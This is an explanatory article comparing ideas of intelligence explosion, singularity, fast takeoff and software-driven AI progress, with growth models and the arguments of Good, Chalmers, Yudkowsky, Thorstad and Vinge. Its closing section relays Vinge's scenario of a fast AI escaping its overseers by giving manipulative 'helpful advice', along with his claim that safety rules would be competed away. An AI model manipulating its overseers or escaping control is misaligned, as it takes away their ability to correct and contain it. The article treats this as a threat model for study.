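# The Intelligence Explosion, the Singularity, Fast Takeoff and Software-Driven AI Progress: What Each Idea Claims

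## What do intelligence explosion, singularity and takeoff mean?

The intelligence explosion, the singularity, fast takeoff and software-driven progress are four ideas about how artificial intelligence (AI) might come to improve very rapidly. Each is about a different aspect of that change. The intelligence explosion is about what would cause it, and the singularity, as Vernor Vinge used the word, is about whether anyone could foresee what comes after it. Fast takeoff is about how long the change takes, and software-driven progress is about which input drives it. People often use the names interchangeably, and AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI safety, notes that their meanings overlap and have sometimes changed.

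### The four ideas

An intelligence explosion is a series of improvements in which machines design better machines and each round makes the next one quicker or larger. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can (quoted in Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). Recursive self-improvement, a related term, means only that AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and this process may speed up, hold steady or fade. Journalists often overlook that distinction. For example, the Hindustan Times article *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (June 2026) describes recursive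 self-improvement as a loop whose gains grow with every pass, which is the definition of an intelligence explosion.

"Singularity" has two main senses. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which our models of the future fail. The best-known statement of this sense is Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for the near-vertical stretch of a long exponential trend in technology. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, also held that people can say meaningful things about life beyond it. Some writers also use the word for Good's idea, the intelligence explosion. LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this discussion, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with sorting the usage into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon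 (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good).

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, or to an economy that AI has transformed. The endpoint is often superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "foom", happens too quickly for society to respond while it is under way. The familiar version of this idea comes from a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism people usually have in mind, but the definition doesn't require it. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by human researchers might produce leaps large enough to bring about a fast takeoff first.

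Software-driven progress is the part of AI's improvement that does not come from more or better chips. The stronger claim is that software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion, even if the stock of chips stayed fixed. This is called a software intelligence explosion, a term that appears in 2025 work by Forethought, a research organisation. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the scenario is distinctive because physical manufacturing would not hold it back.

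The main dates are these:

- 1950s: the mathematician John von Neumann, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased, talks of accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity" in human history.
- 1965: Good's paper appears. Good opens it by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.
- 1983: Vinge publishes an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives as his first in print on the singularity. The fuller essay follows ten years later.
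- 2001: Kurzweil publishes his essay, and in 2005 a book, *The Singularity Is Near*.
- 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky hold their debate.
- 2018: the AI researcher Paul Christiano revives and extends Hanson's side of it in a post called "Takeoff Speeds", as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts.
- 2025: Forethought publishes its papers on the software intelligence explosion.

### Compute and software

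Two inputs determine how capable an AI system is. The first is compute, the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI systems. A developer can get more of it by having better chips or more chips, and Davidson and colleagues treat these as separate processes because they take different amounts of time. Putting a new chip technology into existing factories and producing a useful stock of chips takes many months, while building a new factory takes years. Helen Toner, who leads a think-tank at Georgetown University, points out in the Hindustan Times article that a company must divide its limited computing capacity between serving paying customers, training future models and running open-ended research.

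Software is everything that raises AI capability on fixed hardware. It includes training algorithms, training data, adjustments made after the main training run, and the programs developers build around the finished model. Software has the shortest time lag because the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model, and many improvements do not require a new training run.

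Researchers combine the two inputs into one measure, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since some reference date. If a laboratory doubles its chips and finds a training method that needs half as much computation, its effective compute quadruples. Davidson and colleagues estimate that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, has in recent years taken roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

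Much of the work behind software progress is routine. Some people work on the theory of AI and others turn it into code. Systems engineers scale up small trial models, others find or generate new training data, and safety teams check the output. A large part of the day is spent connecting components from outside suppliers, finding faults in hardware and software, and adjusting the settings of a training run until the results look sound.

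Hindustan Times gives a simple example. In 2019 OpenAI trained its model GPT-2 in 168 hours on 32 chips, or 5,376 chip-hours. In 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a chatbot of about the same ability in three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours. Not all of this 224-fold reduction came from better software, because a 2026 chip does far more in an hour than a 2019 chip. Over some months, Karpathy cut the training time to just over two hours. An AI agent he set to work on the problem then cut it to one hour and 39 minutes within about a week. The agent chose better starting values and widened the span of text the model attends to. Karpathy considered none of its changes particularly novel, but their effects added up.

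### Three growth curves

Arguments about rapid progress rely on three curves that look similar at first and then diverge. We can compare them using a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles in the first year, with t as the time in years.

In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, here a year. The percentage growth rate never changes, however large the quantity becomes.

In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. For example, a quantity might double once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. The first doubling takes a year, the second about 0.58 of a year and the third about 0.42. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but infinitely many of them would still take an infinite amount of time, so the quantity is finite at every date.

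In hyperbolic growth, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes 1 year, the second 1/2 a year, the third 1/4 and so on, together they take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years, at which point the formula reaches infinity.

| Years elapsed (t) | Exponential: 2^t | Double exponential: 2^(2^t − 1) | Hyperbolic: 2/(2 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
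| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | no meaning |
| 5 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | no meaning |

The growth rate is constant on the exponential curve. On the double exponential, it rises with the number of doublings so far. On the hyperbola, it rises in proportion to the quantity itself, which is much stronger feedback.

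Mathematicians call the date at which the hyperbolic formula goes to infinity a singularity, which causes some confusion because neither Vinge nor Kurzweil defines his singularity that way. Kurzweil says explicitly that growth rates stay finite. He infers double exponential growth from data on 49 calculators and computers. The computing speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Three shrinking doubling times would also fit a hyperbola, so figures of this kind show that growth has sped up, but not whether it is double exponential or hyperbolic.

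World population is a standard example of growth with shrinking doubling times. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives rounded figures of about 200 million people in the year 0, followed by five doublings that took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, ending at 6.4 billion in 2000. If the pattern had held, the population would reach 12.8 billion before 2040. It is now a little over 8 billion, and growth has slowed. Such curves usually level off into an S shape as returns diminish or growth nears a physical limit.

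A feedback loop does not always raise the growth rate, as a numerical example in the same paper shows. Suppose 200 units of accumulated input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output, 2 units, is reinvested as new input. Input is then growing at 1%. Once input has doubled to 400, the growth rate depends on how much output has risen. If output has also doubled, to 40, reinvestment is 4 units and growth is still 1%, which is exponential growth. If output has more than doubled, to 50 for example, growth rises to 1.25% and doubling times begin to shorten. If output has reached only 30, growth falls to 0.75%. For AI, the input is research effort and the output is better AI, and only evidence can settle whether the returns are high enough to raise the growth rate.

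### Speeding up, being fast and being sudden

Progress accelerates if each step takes less time than the one before. It is fast if a lot of it happens in a given time. It is sudden, or discontinuous, if a single advance is far above the previous trend. Much of the argument about takeoff comes from people confusing the three.

World population accelerated for most of two thousand years but was never fast by the standards of this debate, since its quickest doubling took four decades. Progress can also be fast without accelerating. This would happen if AI systems took over AI research and the interval between GPT-sized steps dropped from two years to three months, then stayed there. Davidson and colleagues call the drop an initial speed-up and distinguish it from later acceleration. They would still call this an intelligence explosion if the new pace were high enough, which is a looser use of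 the term than Good's. Hanson's forecast is similar, at least as summarised in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an attempt to map the disagreements in this field. In that summary, he expects no intelligence explosion, but an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

Whether progress is accelerating depends partly on what one measures. Suppose each GPT-sized step in capability needs a thousand times more effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Effective compute then rises by a larger amount each year, but a new step still arrives every three years. The steps would come faster and faster only if effective compute grew faster than exponentially.

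Suddenness is a separate idea, and one way to measure it is to count how many years of progress at the earlier rate a single advance delivers at once. Using this measure in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts finds that jumps worth more than about ten years are rare in technology. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes ways AI might be an exception. A system may be useless until its last part is in place. For example, a copy of a human brain that is 99% complete would probably not have anything like 99% of a brain's abilities. Or so many chips may already exist when the right software arrives that its owners can immediately run it at enormous scale. Neither route requires machines to improve themselves, and progress could return to its old pace after the jump.

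A very fast takeoff doesn't need a jump either. The hyperbola in the table has no break before the two-year mark. It starts at a growth rate of 50% a year and has reached only about 100 a week before the end, yet it passes every finite number in that last week. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It gives about a 15% chance that this takes less than a year, even if progress is continuous.

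The usual terms obscure this. Christiano's "slow takeoff" means a smooth one, and he expects it to end in hyperbolic growth. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI that improves gradually can help with AI research throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff that help arrives only towards the end. Several people who replied to the post would rather drop the adjectives and state a starting point, an end point and a length of time.

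## What does the argument for an intelligence explosion claim?

Good argues that if people build a certain kind of machine, a series of better machines will follow. He had this idea some years before his 1965 paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, cites a 1959 text in which Good suggests that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. Alan Turing, who had worked with Good on early computers, predicted in 1951 that once machines could think at all, they would soon surpass people.

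### Good's premises

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a high bar. The machine has to beat the best person at every kind of intellectual work, and by a wide margin, so a system that writes superb code but chooses experiments badly would not qualify. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
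2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines design better ones still, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good only supposes here that people will build such a machine, and he makes a separate forecast about it. Few would deny that design is intellectual work, so by definition the machine would be a better designer than any person. The last step is the difficult one, because a machine that designs better than people cannot necessarily design a machine better than itself.

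The philosopher David Chalmers fills part of this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He points out that people designed the first such machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it can design better machines than people can, it can design one better than itself. But this reasoning covers only the first machine. For the series to continue, we must also assume that each smarter machine is a better designer than the slightly less smart one before it.

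Good concluded that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition affects whether people benefit, but the explosion could happen even if the machine is not docile.

### Speed, size, hardware and date

Good's core argument of 1965 contains no numbers. His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), is a little more specific about the pace. He uses "explosive" to mean far faster than any science has ever advanced, and he imagines medicine making giant strides every month. He does not say how much better each machine would be than the last, or whether the gains would grow, hold steady or shrink.

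Good is also vague about hardware. His 1962 plan was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much on one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and then a small percentage more to reach a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a far more economical and larger one. A more economical machine requires better design and a larger one requires more hardware, so Good's explosion is a broader idea than the software intelligence explosion, which holds the stock of chips fixed. In the 1965 paper, Good expects the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declines to guess how later ones would work, since machines would be designing them. In another passage, reproduced on the website organism.earth, he adds that the machine would probably have to do many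 things in parallel, even though its parts might run a million times faster than the brain's.

The 1962 essay also raises two doubts. Machines might reach a limit and remain merely very useful for jobs such as retrieving information, although Good thought it more likely than not that no such limit exists. And a selfish machine might not design its own replacement. Good suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

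Good's argument doesn't depend on his forecast of when the first ultraintelligent machine would be built. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and in 1962 he had guessed 1978. Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the twentieth-century forecast directly after the definition, with only an ellipsis between them, which makes the date look like part of the argument. The forecast was wrong, but this doesn't refute the conditional claim, because nobody had built the machine that was supposed to set off the explosion. It does show that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build. Chalmers draws a similar lesson from the history of AI, in which one promising method after another disappointed the people who pioneered it.

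### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers restates the argument as a set of premises, so that a critic has to say which one is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He also assumes that there are no "defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

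He offers two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

Whether AI then leads to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible, because a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Emulations might still help researchers find another method, for example by running on faster hardware.

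The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose we can score intelligence, and the first AI+ scores δ times as high as its human designers. If the thesis holds, this system can create one that scores at least δ times as high as itself, and so on. After n generations, the score is at least δⁿ times the human level. If a hundred times the human level counts as superintelligence, the thesis only has to hold for log 100 / log δ generations, rounded up, which is 49 when each generation scores 10% higher than the last.

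The argument also works without a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that ability and the others we care about. Good's version requires a machine that surpasses people at everything, but here a system could start the series by surpassing them only at designing its successor. Chalmers adds that, in principle, a system well below human level overall could start it too. But the argument's significance then depends heavily on the correlation, because an explosion in programming ability would not be very interesting if scientific ability did not follow.

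Chalmers regards proportionality as the most crucial assumption in the argument and thinks rejecting it is perhaps the most promising way to resist the conclusion. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered 26 commentaries and expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on proportionality.

### Three series of gains

A numerical example shows how much depends on this assumption. Start with a system at level 1 and let each generation design the next.

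In one series that satisfies proportionality, each generation is 10% better than the last and takes a year to build. After n years, the level is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level. This is ordinary exponential growth, with the level doubling about every seven years.

Now suppose each gain is half the one before. Chalmers uses the sequence 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on to illustrate diminishing returns. Every generation is still better than the last, but the level after many generations is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which never passes 1.214, or about 21% above where it started.

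Finally, if the gain stays at 10% but each generation takes half as long as the one before (a year, six months, three months and so on), infinitely many generations fit into two years, and the level rises without limit. Hyperbolic growth has the same pattern, with doubling times that keep shrinking.

| Generation | Level with 10% gains | Level with halving gains | Date at equal intervals | Date at halving intervals |
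|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.100 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 | 5 years | 1.94 years |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 | 10 years | 17 hours before 2 years |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.214 | 20 years | 1 minute before 2 years |
| 49 | 107 | 1.214 | 49 years | a ten-millionth of a second before 2 years |

In the last column, the system is still only 2.6 times as good as at the start when seventeen hours remain. Nearly all of the growth falls in those final hours, which are too short for anyone to build anything, and physical limits would end the series long before the formula reached infinity. Shorter intervals also cannot make up for shrinking gains. If the gains and the intervals both halve, the system still stops at 1.214, within two years.

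### Faster minds and smarter minds

The halving intervals come from a different argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AI systems take over the work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, even if no later system is more intelligent than the first.

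Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so either explosion could happen without the other. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter examined the difference in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers. He considered a simulated society that runs, together with its surroundings, on computers that keep getting faster. An outside observer would see the society speed up, but its inhabitants would notice no change because their thoughts and their world would speed up together. They would be no smarter than before and still unable to solve any problem that had been beyond them.

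Speed does matter to everyone else, who would see a century of research done in a year. But this holds only for research that speeds up along with the researchers. A mind running a thousand times faster than ours would still have to wait for a chip factory to be built at the ordinary pace. Chalmers argues that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. This is plausible, although Chalmers thereby concedes that an explosion in Good's sense may not happen.

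### Yudkowsky's condition

Yudkowsky (2007) states a stronger requirement than Good's. For the feedback to run away, each improvement in intelligence must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If k is the average number of further improvements, the halving gains in the example have a k of one half and the steady 10% gains have a k of exactly one, so proportionality in its simplest form is the borderline case. If each gain were 1.1 times the one before (10%, then 11%, then 12.1%), the system would be 4.4 times as good after ten generations, compared with 2.6 times for steady 10% gains, even if every generation took the same time.

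*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) develops the comparison between an intelligence explosion and a nuclear chain reaction. In the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The level doubled this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same growth per round can therefore be manageable or catastrophic, depending on how long each round takes. For AI, the corresponding delay is the time it takes to turn a discovery into a better system, which is shortest for software.

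Yudkowsky uses "return on cognitive reinvestment" to mean the gain from applying an AI system's intellectual work to developing better algorithms, building faster computers or adding more computers. He sketches three positions on how large this return is.

He calls the case where k is below one the intelligence fizzle. Many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w). Reinvesting that improvement raises it to log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000, the improvement is 6.908, using the natural logarithm. One round of reinvestment raises it to 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing.

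In the intelligence combustion, k is slightly above one. The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, AI systems would gradually raise the growth rate as they took over more of the work, and no single system would contribute more than a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 debate.

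Yudkowsky defends the intelligence explosion scenario, in which k is well above one and the delays are short. His main evidence is human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the difficulty of producing a better mind does not seem to have risen exponentially. He also argues that human history understates the possible return, because people who invented farming or computers could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could do the equivalent.

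The evolutionary evidence is weak. Yudkowsky calls his short version of it incredibly oversimplified, and natural selection is so unlike engineering that the time it took may tell us little about how hard the same steps would be for engineers. The point about reinvestment is better because it explains why past growth may be a poor guide, though it does not show that k exceeds one. Yudkowsky treats the size of the return as an open problem and asks each side to write down its growth curve and say which historical facts would refute it.

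### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad directly challenges the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers the claim that it would extraordinary, and thinks people should give it very little credence until its defenders produce equally extraordinary evidence.

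Thorstad attacks a stronger claim than the one Chalmers defends. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he thinks is often too slow to count as an explosion. Chalmers's claim requires only that superintelligence arrive within decades of AI+, so twenty years would satisfy it. Much of Thorstad's case therefore applies to growth that accelerates towards infinity and is weaker against long exponential growth. His other objections are more specific, and several apply to both kinds of growth.

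**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. From 1971 to 2014, the chip industry kept up with Moore's law by doubling hardware capacity every two years, but it had to greatly increase its spending and staff because research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that handing research to machines would not help, because the problem itself gets harder.

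Chalmers had anticipated this kind of worry. He expected that a 10% gain in ability would produce breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and argued that a small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the difference was small, and notes that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did. These points are convincing, because one example cannot support a claim about dozens of generations.

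Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment is a better reply. The figures for drugs and chips come from fields where the problem got harder while the researchers' brains stayed the same. In an intelligence explosion, the researchers improve too. Diminishing returns would then slow the process, but it would fade only if the problem's difficulty grew faster than the researchers' ability. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, and Forethought tries to determine this for software in its 2025 papers by estimating the returns to research.

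A process can run no faster than its slowest part, or bottleneck, allows. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time become instantaneous and the other steps don't speed up, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, and adds that mining, power supply and factory construction would not become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

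Yudkowsky observes that an intelligent agent looks for a way around an obstacle, unlike a heap of uranium, which does not resist when someone inserts a control rod. The tenfold limit assumes that the steps stay the same, but a better designer might drop the slow one. This reply is fair where a substitute for the slow step exists, but much less persuasive where the step requires a factory or a long experiment. How far AI research depends on such steps is an empirical question that neither writer settles.

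**Physical limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to greater machine intelligence to run into similar limits eventually.

Chalmers agrees that limits exist but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them, because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper bound. He also expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. This seems right about limits far above the human level, which would stop an explosion without making it unimportant. But Thorstad's examples of limits include money and electricity, which could run short long before the laws of physics mattered.

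**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

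Yudkowsky, discussing the chess figures in 2013, accepted that exponentially more computing power gives roughly linear gains in Elo, the rating system for chess players, but added that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware. Whether the gains look linear also depends on the scale. Each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had warned that an argument which succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one. His warning applies to arguments both for and against an explosion. An explosion depends on how much better each system is at designing the next, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

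Thorstad's criticism is most effective against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* sets out a simple growth equation. In it, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it ("optimization power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). If design effort is proportional to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = I² and growth is hyperbolic. To support the second case, Bostrom supposes that AI has doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant and that more transistors did not bring proportionally more intelligence, both of which suggest that recalcitrance has been rising.

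Even a slow rise in recalcitrance makes growth much slower. If recalcitrance rises as the square root of I, the equation becomes dI/dt = √I, and a system that starts at level 1 reaches 36 after ten units of time, compared with about 22,000 under constant recalcitrance. Under Bostrom's assumption, the formula goes to infinity after one unit. These figures assume that design effort grows in proportion to intelligence. If better AI also brought in more money, more chips and more copies of itself, effort could grow faster and offset some or all of the rise in recalcitrance.

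## What did Vernor Vinge mean by the singularity?

Vinge accepted Good's argument and drew a conclusion from it about forecasting. If some future minds surpass ours at all intellectual work, then anyone predicting what happens after they arrive is trying to predict minds better than their own. Vinge therefore used "the singularity" to mean both the arrival of these minds and the claim that people can't foresee what happens afterward. Someone can expect these minds to arrive without accepting that claim.

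### A novelist's problem

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published about 900 words on the idea in *Omni*. In the central passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he predicts that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own and compares the result to the centre of a black hole, where the equations of physics stop giving usable answers. He was worried about the effect on fiction, because an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough to keep the world understandable.

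Vinge returned to this in the 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He said science-fiction writers had once put the future they couldn't imagine millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now reached it within a lifetime or so. A novelist, however, needs to know what people in the future talk about and how they spend their days, while someone planning for that future may need only a few broad facts, such as whether people survive.

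### How Vinge departs from von Neumann

Vinge knew that von Neumann had used the word before him. The source is an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam (1958) recalls their conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam does not say which of them put it that way. The passage does not mention thinking machines, though just before it Ulam quotes von Neumann's fear that people might lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things.

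Vinge concludes that von Neumann was thinking of normal progress, which fits von Neumann's other writing. In a 1955 article, partly reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, von Neumann observes that technological changes smaller than those then in prospect had profoundly transformed political and social relationships. Vinge, by contrast, considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. If medicine, energy and computing all improved a hundredfold in a decade but nothing became more intelligent than humans, there would be no singularity in his sense.

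Later retellings make von Neumann's idea sound closer to Vinge's than Ulam's text supports. The Long Now Foundation (2004), summarising a talk by the novelist Bruce Sterling, credits von Neumann with the idea of change beyond social control or even comprehension. Vinge said in a 2001 interview that von Neumann expected the situation to become unknowable. But Ulam reports only that life could not continue as we know it, which is a claim about the size of the change and doesn't imply that the change would be unknowable.

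### What Vinge adds to Good's runaway

Vinge takes from Good the idea that better minds build still better ones. He adds that each round would take less time, and supports this with an analogy from evolution. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because natural selection tests each variation in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals.

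The analogy gives a reason to expect one large increase in speed, but it doesn't show that more would follow. Whether they would depends on the returns discussed in the previous section. A simulation also can't replace every experiment, because someone first has to learn enough about the world to simulate it correctly.

Vinge nevertheless expected the singularity to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps surprising the researchers who caused it. In a later essay quoted by Gizmodo, he thinks the world could change within hours, again citing the rise of humans and also how fast malicious software such as the Slammer worm can spread. The worm is a weak precedent, because copying an existing program is much easier than designing a better one.

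He also thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Good had counted on the machine being docile, but Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

### Four routes

Good wrote about machines, but Vinge's event can happen in any of four ways:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
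- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification (IA), and thought it very likely that IA would be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. His main reason was that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain, so building on a working mind should be easier than first understanding what a mind is and then constructing one. He also pointed out that people already amplify their intelligence without noticing, whenever they get better at finding information or passing it on. In 1993, he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation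 could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

This example is not enough to support Vinge's claim, because a written test has questions that somebody already knows how to answer, and doing well on one falls far short of designing a better mind. The general argument is stronger, since an amplified human starts at the human level and only has to exceed it. But relying on a human brain may slow progress later, if every important decision has to go through a person who thinks at ordinary speed.

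Some of Vinge's proposals were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, or designing software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. He also proposed surgically linking computers to the brain, and estimated that a link carrying only 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to communicate through menus. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but surgeons would need to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely.

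Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly the safer route to the singularity, but he admits that he didn't. One of his informal reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Humans also have an evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than one that inherited this tendency.

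By 1998 he no longer considered IA the most probable course. In a message that Hanson posted to an email list (Hanson 1998, *Singularity*), Vinge ranked the possibilities as of that September, with a very hard takeoff first, no singularity second, and IA tied for third. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he counted biological research as another form of IA.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

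Vinge distinguishes a weakly superhuman mind, which is equivalent to a human one but runs much faster, from a strongly superhuman mind, which is different in kind. He suggests that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not produce a human insight even after a thousand years of experience, though a cleverly rewired dog's mind might do better.

Vinge argued that speed alone would make such a mind hard to control. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of planning by the prisoner would take about five minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that led to escape. He thought building strict rules into the machine would be no better, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour machines without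 them.

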